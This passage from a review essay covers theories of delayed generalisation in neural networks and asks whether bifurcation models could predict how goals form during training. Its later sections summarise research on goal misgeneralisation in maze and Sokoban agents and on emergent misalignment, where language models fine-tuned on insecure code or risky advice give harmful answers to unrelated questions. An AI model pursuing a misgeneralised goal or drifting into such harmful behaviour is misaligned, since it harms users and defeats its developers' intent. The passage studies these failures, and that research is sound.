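If chance decided the outcome at step 261, most of the ranking should have been settled soon afterwards, but much of it changed after step 1,000. Yang says that the theory predicts a positive correlation but not its size. Almost any gradual learning process would also give a positive correlation, because a feature that is already selective has less left to learn. An experiment could test for the bifurcation specifically by moving the crossing to a different step and checking whether the rise in correlation moves with it.

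The result is also limited because Yang used only 15 parts of speech. A feature that responds to place names or to a particular phrase may be easy to interpret and still score poorly. Yang did rule out the possibility that the pure features merely respond to very common words, since the correlation was similar for rare and common tokens.

The language model's weights stayed fixed in this experiment, so the ranking predicts which features the autoencoder will find, but not when the language model formed them.

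### Delays from slow growth

Other theories explain the delay without a probe. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* assumes that the network generalises once weight decay has shrunk its weights far enough. With η for the learning rate, the predicted delay is

ln(V₁/V₂) / (2κηγ)

V₁ and V₂ measure the size of the weights when the network has fitted its training examples and when it generalises, and κ is a constant fitted to each architecture. The average errors were between 18 and 23 per cent. When the experimenters froze the size of the weights or the weight decay, none of the six runs generalised, whereas all three ordinary runs did.

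This formula makes the delay proportional to 1/γ, which is close to Yang's fit, although a tenfold reduction in weight decay lengthened Yang's delay 16.5 times. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts that the delay is also inversely proportional to the learning rate, but in its sweep a 20-fold reduction in the learning rate lengthened the delay about 120 times. The paper attributes part of the excess to noise and to the time needed to confirm that a run has generalised.

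*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) shows that a network can grok without weight decay. In its model, each input has one useful feature, equal to the correct label (+1 or −1) times a small number s, and d random features unrelated to the label. The network multiplies the useful feature by two weights, u and v, and adds a weighted sum of the random features. The useful feature therefore contributes θ = suv times the label to the network's output.

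The weights on the random features adjust quickly. With n training examples, they can fit a fraction d/n of whatever the useful feature leaves unexplained, which is enough for high training accuracy but no help on new examples. Only a fraction ρ = 1 − d/n then remains to drive the growth of θ. If u and v start equal, the slow motion is

dθ/dt = 2sρθ(1 − θ) − 2γθ

This reduces many weights to one slow variable. Gning and Dohmatob justify the reduction with Fenichel's theory of slow manifolds, which applies when some variables move much faster than others.

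In one experiment, n = 400, d = 360 and s = 0.01, and test accuracy reaches 95 per cent when θ is about 0.83. Without weight decay, the equation gives a delay of about 4,250 units of time if θ starts at 0.001, and about 5,400 if it starts at 0.0001. In the simulations, the delay grew with the logarithm of the initial value of 1/θ, as in a saddle escape. The equation agrees with the simulations better than the spectral gap would suggest, given that the slowest combination of random features relaxes at a rate of about 0.0026, close to the early growth rate of θ, 0.002.

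Weight decay lengthens the delay here, the opposite of its effect in Yang's runs. A decay of 0.0001 raises the delay from 4,250 to about 5,200. Above about 0.00017, test accuracy never reaches 95 per cent, although θ still grows. The bifurcation, where the network stops learning the useful feature, occurs only at γ = sρ = 0.001. An experimenter who judged the critical weight decay only by whether runs reached 95 per cent would put it at about a sixth of its true value.

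The variable θ is interpretable, and the forecast uses only quantities known before training. But Gning and Dohmatob supplied the useful feature as an input, so their network only has to amplify it, whereas a network that learns modular arithmetic has to construct its features first.

### A destination computed before training

Jeong and colleagues address that harder case by working out which features the network needs. They treat the network's input as a space with one dimension for each of the 120 rearrangements. The symmetry of the task divides this space into a few subspaces, much as Fourier analysis divides a signal into frequencies. For modular addition, the equivalent subspaces are made up of the cosine and sine waves that researchers had found inside networks after grokking.

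A suitable subspace has to distinguish all 120 rearrangements. The two smallest subspaces that do this have 16 dimensions each, and the theory does not predict which one a network will use. In ordinary runs, a median of 90.5 per cent of the squared size of the embeddings (the vectors that represent the inputs) ended up in such a subspace, compared with about 13 per cent at the start.

When Jeong and colleagues confined the network to the target subspace from the first step, it generalised after 150 steps instead of 64,050. In Xu's experiments on modular arithmetic, by contrast, confining the gradient to a subspace fitted to an earlier run prevented generalisation. If the embeddings keep only whether a rearrangement is even or odd, accuracy over all pairs cannot exceed 1/60 however long the network trains, because 60 answers remain equally likely.

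Confinement also removes 104 dimensions that the network could have used to memorise, so it does not by itself show what happens in an ordinary run. In a more informative second intervention, moving the embeddings towards the target subspace during training made the network generalise earlier, while an equally large move towards a random subspace had little effect.

The share of the embeddings in the target subspace is therefore a good candidate for a reduced variable. Jeong and colleagues expected the delay to equal a constant plus a power of 1/(initial share). They got this form by assuming a growth rate for the share, so the share's equation of motion still has to be derived from gradient descent.

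### Assembly as a rare event

In all these accounts, something grows steadily during the delay. The main alternative is the chance alignment of missing parts that Dong proposed for induction heads. Its general rate is

sites × attempts × drive × e^(−bK) − destruction

Sites are places in the network where the circuit could form, and attempts are how often training produces a new arrangement. The drive depends on the training data, K is the number of missing parts, and b is the penalty for each part. Dong compares this to nucleation, the process in which a crystal starts to grow once enough molecules come together by chance.

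The exponential holds only if an incomplete circuit brings no reward. Dong proves that this condition is met in a task where the answer is whether the sum of K particular bits is odd or even, because knowing any K − 1 of those bits doesn't help predict the answer. In experiments on this task, the time a circuit took to form depended mainly on how many of its parts were missing. With three parts missing, circuits of three, four and five parts took 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps to form.

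Dong then tested Pythia models with 70 to 410 million weights on seven abilities, shortly after each one appeared. Removing one necessary attention head left a median of 16.7 per cent of the ability, while removing a random head left all of it. If each part contributed equally, between 50 and 83 per cent should have remained, but all 32 test cases fell below that prediction.

This shows that the finished circuit needs all its parts, but not that it formed by chance. The two-weight network introduced at the start would pass the same test, because setting either weight to zero removes its whole output. Yet its weights grow together smoothly, and anyone who knows their starting values can predict when they will grow.

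Dong's placebo test has a similar limit. Forecasts of when induction would appear had an error of 8.7 per cent when based on the growth of previous-token attention, and 42.5 per cent, no better than guessing, when based on 200 random heads. The previous-token head clearly carries information about timing, but a deterministic theory in which one part of the circuit helps the next to grow also predicts this. In Dong's forecasts, induction takes 1.24 times as long to appear as its precursor. If the extra wait were memoryless, individual forecasts would typically miss by about 12 per cent, but the median error on six new models was 5 per cent.

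The theory does make a distinctive prediction about data. Dong derives a fold in which the control parameter is the share c of the training data that exercises the ability. A simple equation with the same structure is

dφ/dt = cφ²(1 − φ) − rφ

where φ measures how complete the circuit is and r is the pull of competing tasks. Zero is always stable. Above c = 4r, a second stable state exists, with a barrier between them. Below 4r, a circuit cannot survive even if it has already formed.

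When Dong continued training a 70-million-weight model on text mixed with repeated passages, induction formed in none of the 12 runs where the share of repeated passages was 0.26 or less, but in four of the five runs at 0.28. In a small artificial task, finished circuits dissolved within 200 steps after Dong removed the relevant data. These results are good evidence for a threshold between runs, but weaker evidence that circuits form randomly above it. If zero were a stable state, training without noise would never form the circuit, but Dong cites earlier experiments in which circuits also formed in full-batch training, at times that varied by only about 11 per cent.

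### Separating steady growth from a random event

The spread of onset times across seeds is the easiest evidence to collect. If waiting times are memoryless, their standard deviation equals their mean. Dong found nearly this much variation in the slowest cells of one artificial task, and only 7 per cent in the fastest. Dong later discovered that the networks in the slow cells had solved the task by a shortcut, so it is unclear how many parts they had to assemble.

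Grokking times usually vary much less. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), which repeated ten settings with five seeds each, the standard deviation was typically 8 per cent of the mean and at most 18 per cent. In Yang's runs it was between 10 and 32 per cent. Jeong and colleagues' 20 runs took between 27,600 and 160,500 steps to grok. If those times were memoryless from the first step, the chance that none of the 20 runs would grok before step 27,600 would be about 0.3 per cent.

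A wide spread does not prove that the event is random. Jeong and colleagues used the full training set at every step, so the sixfold range cannot come from batch noise and must come mostly from the different starting conditions. The same caution applies to language models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at widely scattered steps, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. When they took attention patterns from just after the ability emerged and copied them into the model from just before, most of the ability appeared early. This identifies attention as the bottleneck but does not show whether the patterns formed by chance or grew from small initial differences.

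Measuring the variance across runs during training does not settle this either. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) predicts a peak in relative variance whenever parts of a network merge. If two groups of equal size merge, the peak is 1/8 high and occurs when they have merged in a third of the runs. Its height is the same whether the runs differ because of their starting weights or because of later chance events.

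Experiments that change one source of variation at a time can distinguish the two explanations:

| Experiment | Steady growth | Rare random event |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a network during the plateau and continue with different batch orders | The copies change at nearly the same time | Their remaining waits vary about as much as their average |
| Compare the average remaining wait early and late in the plateau | It gets shorter | It stays the same |
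| Increase the noise in the gradient | The delay changes little | The delay changes greatly |
| Train on the full dataset at every step | The change still happens | It takes far longer or never happens |

The last two experiments suggest that grokking comes from steady growth rather than from noise pushing the network over a barrier. Yang's networks and those of Jeong and colleagues generalised in full-batch training, and Jeong and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in gradient noise barely changed the delay. If the network had to cross a barrier five times as high as the original noise intensity, that increase would shorten the wait more than a hundredfold.

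Noise may still matter in other networks. Ersoy and Wiesner trained a linear network on only 25 examples and reproduced a delayed drop in test error, after a plateau of about 1,500 epochs. But they again started the network in the trapped state. A linear network also cannot memorise the random part of their data, so the run lacks the near-perfect training fit that makes grokking surprising.

Copying a network during the plateau would be the most direct test for language models, because the copies share their starting weights and all their training up to that point. The Pythia seeds that Baherwani and colleagues studied have public checkpoints every 1,000 steps. Researchers could take a checkpoint from shortly before an ability appears, train twenty copies on differently ordered data, and measure how much the onset times vary.

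## Applying reduction to goal-like structure

A goal affects what a network does with the abilities its circuits provide. Goal-like structure here means an internal representation of an outcome that causally steers a system's choices across varied situations. For example, an agent's representation of a maze's exit would qualify if changing the representation made the agent head somewhere else from many starting points.

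To write a normal form for goals, researchers would need a number that tracks which outcome guides the network's behaviour, and evidence that changing the underlying representation changes the network's choices. They would also need a control parameter that determines which states are stable, and enough repeated runs to see whether training could have turned out differently. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a reduction for goals that form in training.

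Two studies are close in mathematical form to an account of goals forming during training. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) follows a recurrent network of 81 units as it learns to store patterns. At time 6.5, the state at zero loses stability in a pitchfork bifurcation that creates two attractors. Fold bifurcations at about 22.9 and 35.9 add more. These attractors are potential memories, not goals. *From Vision to Decision* (2026) does describe a choice between two targets, but a robot makes it while moving rather than during training. As the robot moves, a control parameter rises through a pitchfork bifurcation and the robot commits to one target. A slight difference between the targets can decide which one.

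### Two goals that fit the same training

A bifurcation between goals is most plausible when training rewards two of them equally. Suppose an agent is trained to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is always in the top-left corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward. If the agent still heads for the corner after someone moves the cheese, it shows goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated the problem in agents trained on randomly generated video games, and found that more varied training levels can reduce it.

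*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from capability misgeneralisation, where the agent acts incompetently in new situations. An agent that predicts its environment better should be more competent, but it may also pursue the wrong goal more effectively. A test score is therefore a poor reduced variable for goals. In the maze, a better variable would be the share of test levels in which the agent goes to the cheese minus the share in which it goes to the corner, using only levels where the cheese and the corner are far apart.

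The wrong goal can survive training even if it loses the agent reward in some levels. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels, and a corner-seeking agent loses 0.5 of the reward in each of them. Its average loss is only 0.005, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average reward does not rule it out. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that the wrong goal cannot survive in this way if training instead approximately minimises the worst-case shortfall (0.5 in this example). In its grid-world experiments, methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, but they did not always find the policy that the theory requires.

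*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing an agent's training pipeline is enough to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar environments. It covers more than 100 pipelines, with over 250 such environments for each.

### A hypothetical equation for the choice

Nobody has derived an equation of motion for such a choice, but the imperfect pitchfork shows what one might predict:

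dx/dt = h + mx − x³

Let x be positive if the agent pursues the cheese and negative if it pursues the corner. The control parameter is m, and h is a small bias, which might come from the starting weights or from a few levels that distinguish the two goals. When h = 0, the system is the plain pitchfork. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose h = 0.001 and m rises slowly from a negative value. At first the only stable state is close to zero, slightly on the cheese side. As m passes zero, x grows on that side and approaches √m. An opposing bias of 0.002, added before m reached zero, would have sent x to the corner side instead.

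Once m passes about 0.019, the corner state is stable too. From then on, a small opposing bias no longer reverses the choice. The total bias has to exceed 2(m/3)^(3/2) in the other direction, which is where the settled state meets an unstable one in a fold:

| m | Settled x without bias | Opposing bias that undoes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.063 |
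| 1 | 1 | 0.385 |

At m = 0.3, undoing the choice takes about thirty times the bias that would have been enough early on. Removing the opposing bias afterwards does not bring the cheese goal back, so the system shows hysteresis, as Ersoy and Wiesner's linear networks did.

Reversal is also slow near the threshold. With a total opposing bias of 0.064, x takes about 110 units of time to fall to zero, compared with about 10 for a bias of 0.1. In a short experiment, a slow reversal could therefore look like a permanent choice.

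The equation also predicts when different seeds should lead to different outcomes. Suppose m is 0.3 from the start, and the initial x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. With h = 0.001, about 63 per cent of training runs produce a network that goes to the cheese, and the rest produce one that goes to the corner. With h = 0.01, nearly all produce one that goes to the cheese.

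Early sensitivity, later hysteresis and disagreement between seeds would be evidence that training settles into one of two stable states, but they would not show that a bifurcation had occurred. In the example with m fixed at 0.3, all three occur without a bifurcation, because the run is only leaving a saddle. To find the bifurcation, researchers would have to vary m between runs and show that the two end states merge.

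The cheese and the corner are not mirror images, so a realistic equation would probably include a term ax². Shifting x by a/3 removes this term, but the bias then becomes h + am/3 + 2a³/27, which depends on m. The bias may therefore favour one goal early in training and the other later.

### Plans that steer a puzzle-playing agent

The requirement for causal evidence is the easiest to meet. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent has no built-in model of how the puzzle responds to its moves.

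For each square of the grid, one linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the agent's activations) predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square. A second probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. These routes sometimes changed before the agent moved, for instance when two routes led to the same target.

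To test whether these plans influence the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the agent's activations to try to make it choose the long route. For the agent's own path, this worked in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random vectors of similar size. For the route of a box, it worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random vectors.

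This is strong causal evidence for plans, but the intervention did not replace the goal, since it counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level. Changing the goal would mean making the agent push boxes somewhere other than the targets, across many levels. Some evidence suggests that the planning carries over to varied situations, because the agent also formed routes in levels with five or six boxes, and even in levels where Bush and colleagues had removed it from the board.

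They also examined the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million steps of play. The plans became readable mostly early in this period. Over the same checkpoints, the agent began to solve more levels when it had to wait five steps before moving, which gave it extra time to compute.

A reduction would need more than this. The probes' accuracy measures how clearly the agent represents its plans, not which of two outcomes it prefers. Bush and colleagues also had to retrain the probes at each checkpoint, so the variable's definition changed during training. The main results come from a single trained agent, so they cannot show whether training with other seeds would have turned out differently.

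### Settings that prolong the wrong goal

The grid-world experiment of Elliott and colleagues comes closer to providing a control parameter and repeated runs. They varied the share α of levels in which the cheese could be anywhere, and the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards worth less. With α = 0, the cheese is always in the corner and the agent learns to seek only the corner. With α = 1, training gives the agent no reason to favour the corner. At intermediate values of α, the agent typically seeks the corner for a long time before it learns to go straight to the cheese. They trained agents at twelve combinations of α and γ, with 14 or 15 seeds for each.

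The maze is small enough to compute the agent's choices in all 14,520 possible states, so the study could measure exactly how far the agent was from each type of behaviour. It did not look for a representation of the cheese or the corner inside the network. The corner-seeking agent also learned to pass through the cheese when it was on the way, so the two goals are not opposites, as they would be in a pitchfork bifurcation.

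The best policy for any share α above zero is to go straight to the cheese. Between 0 and 1, changing α mainly changes which stages the agent passes through and how long they last. Although α looks like a control parameter, this behaviour is closer to a saddle escape than to a bifurcation between runs.

Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of training steps before reliable corner-seeking begins:

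steps = −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the formula gives about 990 steps. The fit is close (R² = 0.993, errors of at most 9.1 per cent), but they chose the coefficients after the runs and did not derive the formula from an equation of motion. The formula predicts when the agent adopts the wrong goal, but not when it gives that goal up. The positive coefficient of α is surprising, because they argue that more varied cheese positions should increase the incentive to leave the earlier, half-random behaviour.

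At α = 0.7 and γ = 0.98, training went through the corner-seeking stage with some seeds and skipped it with others. Both paths led to the same final behaviour, so this is not the split into two lasting goals that the hypothetical equation predicts.

Their theory explains why a wrong goal might persist. It balances regret (lost reward) against complexity, measured by the local learning coefficient. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the average estimates of this coefficient were 28 for the half-random stage, 126 for corner-seeking and 329 for cheese-seeking. The theory predicts a switch from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking when n/ln n equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret, where n is the number of episodes seen. If corner-seeking had 0.1 more regret than cheese-seeking, the switch would come after about 20,000 episodes. If the difference were only 0.01, it would come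 after about 250,000. These regret differences are illustrative, and the prediction applies to a probability distribution over weights, not directly to ordinary training.

### Sudden turns in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code or give bad advice also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Several studies from 2025 described this change as sudden, which would make it a candidate for a jump between stable states.

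*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a signal that Turner and colleagues had linked to such a transition. The signal detects sharp turns in the path of a small set of added weights by comparing their movement over the previous five steps with their movement over the next five. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The signal peaked near step 200 of the first round, but the peak did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. In later rounds the weights turned repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

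The same cycles test for hysteresis, but the apparent evidence for it depended largely on a difference in answer length. Initially, about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice failed to bring it back. The safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

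Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. Two models became misaligned with both seeds and three with only one. Those three resemble the predicted disagreement between seeds, but a run counted as misaligned only if its effect was statistically significant. For one 70-billion-weight model, the alignment score fell by 0.99 points in one run and 2.06 in the other, relative to a model trained on secure code, and only the larger fall was significant. The two runs could differ only in degree, and it would take many more seeds to see whether the results form two groups.

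On average, the models in these runs had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch, which split the change in behaviour during fine-tuning into components. Alignment accounted for only about 3 per cent of the total change and deteriorated last, after style and persona. A score that combined all these components would therefore mostly reflect the others.

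In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for a second stable state. They varied the learning schedule in one fine-tuning task, hoping to reach a solution that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example. Activations from before fine-tuning also helped to predict how aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. In the imperfect pitchfork, these results would fit a large bias towards one branch better than a nearly even choice between two, but they would also fit a gradual change with only one stable state.

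### Early and late interventions

The clearest difference between early and late interventions comes from a model that answers questions about videos. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) trained the model by reinforcement learning until it began to rely on a shortcut instead of the video, then continued training from three checkpoints with the same penalty on the shortcut and the same number of extra steps. A score measuring the shortcut fell to 0.60 when the penalty began before the shortcut formed, but only to about 0.74–0.78 when it began as the shortcut was forming. The score stayed at about 0.78–0.88 when the penalty began after the shortcut was established.

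This resembles hysteresis, but the experiment compared scores after a fixed number of steps, and the late runs might have caught up with more training. With an intermediate penalty applied from the start, the shortcut formed and then reversed.

Early training also has effects in networks that have no goals. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) repeated an experiment in which an image classifier trains on deficient data first, and found that its accuracy was still lower after 160 further epochs on clean data. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that changing a single weight early in training makes two otherwise identical runs diverge. Networks with different weights can still have the same goals, so a test of the imperfect pitchfork would have to compare what the networks choose.

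### Objections to a single variable

Goals may be spread over so many parts of a network that no small set of variables describes them. But some behaviours are simple to control. Rao and colleagues cite work in which a single direction in a model's activations controlled whether it refused requests, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which adding a single vector produced broad misalignment. These results make a reduced variable more plausible, but a direction that steers a trained model need not obey a closed equation during training.

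If goals form gradually, there may be no transition to predict. In the hypothetical equation with h = 0.1, x rises smoothly from 0.27 to 0.67 as m goes from −0.3 to 0.3, and the other goal never becomes stable in that range. A reduction could still forecast the rise, but there would be no critical moment at which to intervene.

Goals may also depend on context. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35 per cent of prompts outside their training topics. A single x for the whole model would average over situations in which different outcomes steer it. Researchers could define a separate x for each kind of situation, but they would have to show that a few such variables are enough.

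There is also no agreed way to measure a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point and proposes combining behavioural tests with probes of the model's activations. In its case study, a language model moved through a grid towards a goal. The activations encoded the approximate positions of the model and the goal, but as the model reasoned, they shifted towards encoding its choice of next action. A probe could therefore give different readings before and after reasoning, even if the model's goal stays the same.

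*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* measures misalignment continuously, as the change in how strongly a model favours a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one. This preference rose on average in all three models. A continuous measure avoids the jumps that a pass-or-fail score can create, but it describes preferences between given answers, not the representation that produces them.

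Finally, reinforcement learning changes its own data, because the agent's choices determine what it experiences. The loss can still be fixed, because in an unchanging environment the expected reward depends only on the weights. The simplest methods follow an estimate of the expected reward's gradient, so the standard reduction could apply to their average motion, although the noise would depend on the current policy.

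The match is often less exact. Even the simple method that Elliott and colleagues used departs slightly from the gradient, because it discounts rewards from the current step instead of from the start of the episode. Many other methods train a second network to estimate future rewards, or change the reward model or the environment during training. The combined system may not follow the gradient of any single loss, so it can cycle, as in the earlier example of two competing learners. The imperfect pitchfork cannot represent cycles because it has only one variable.
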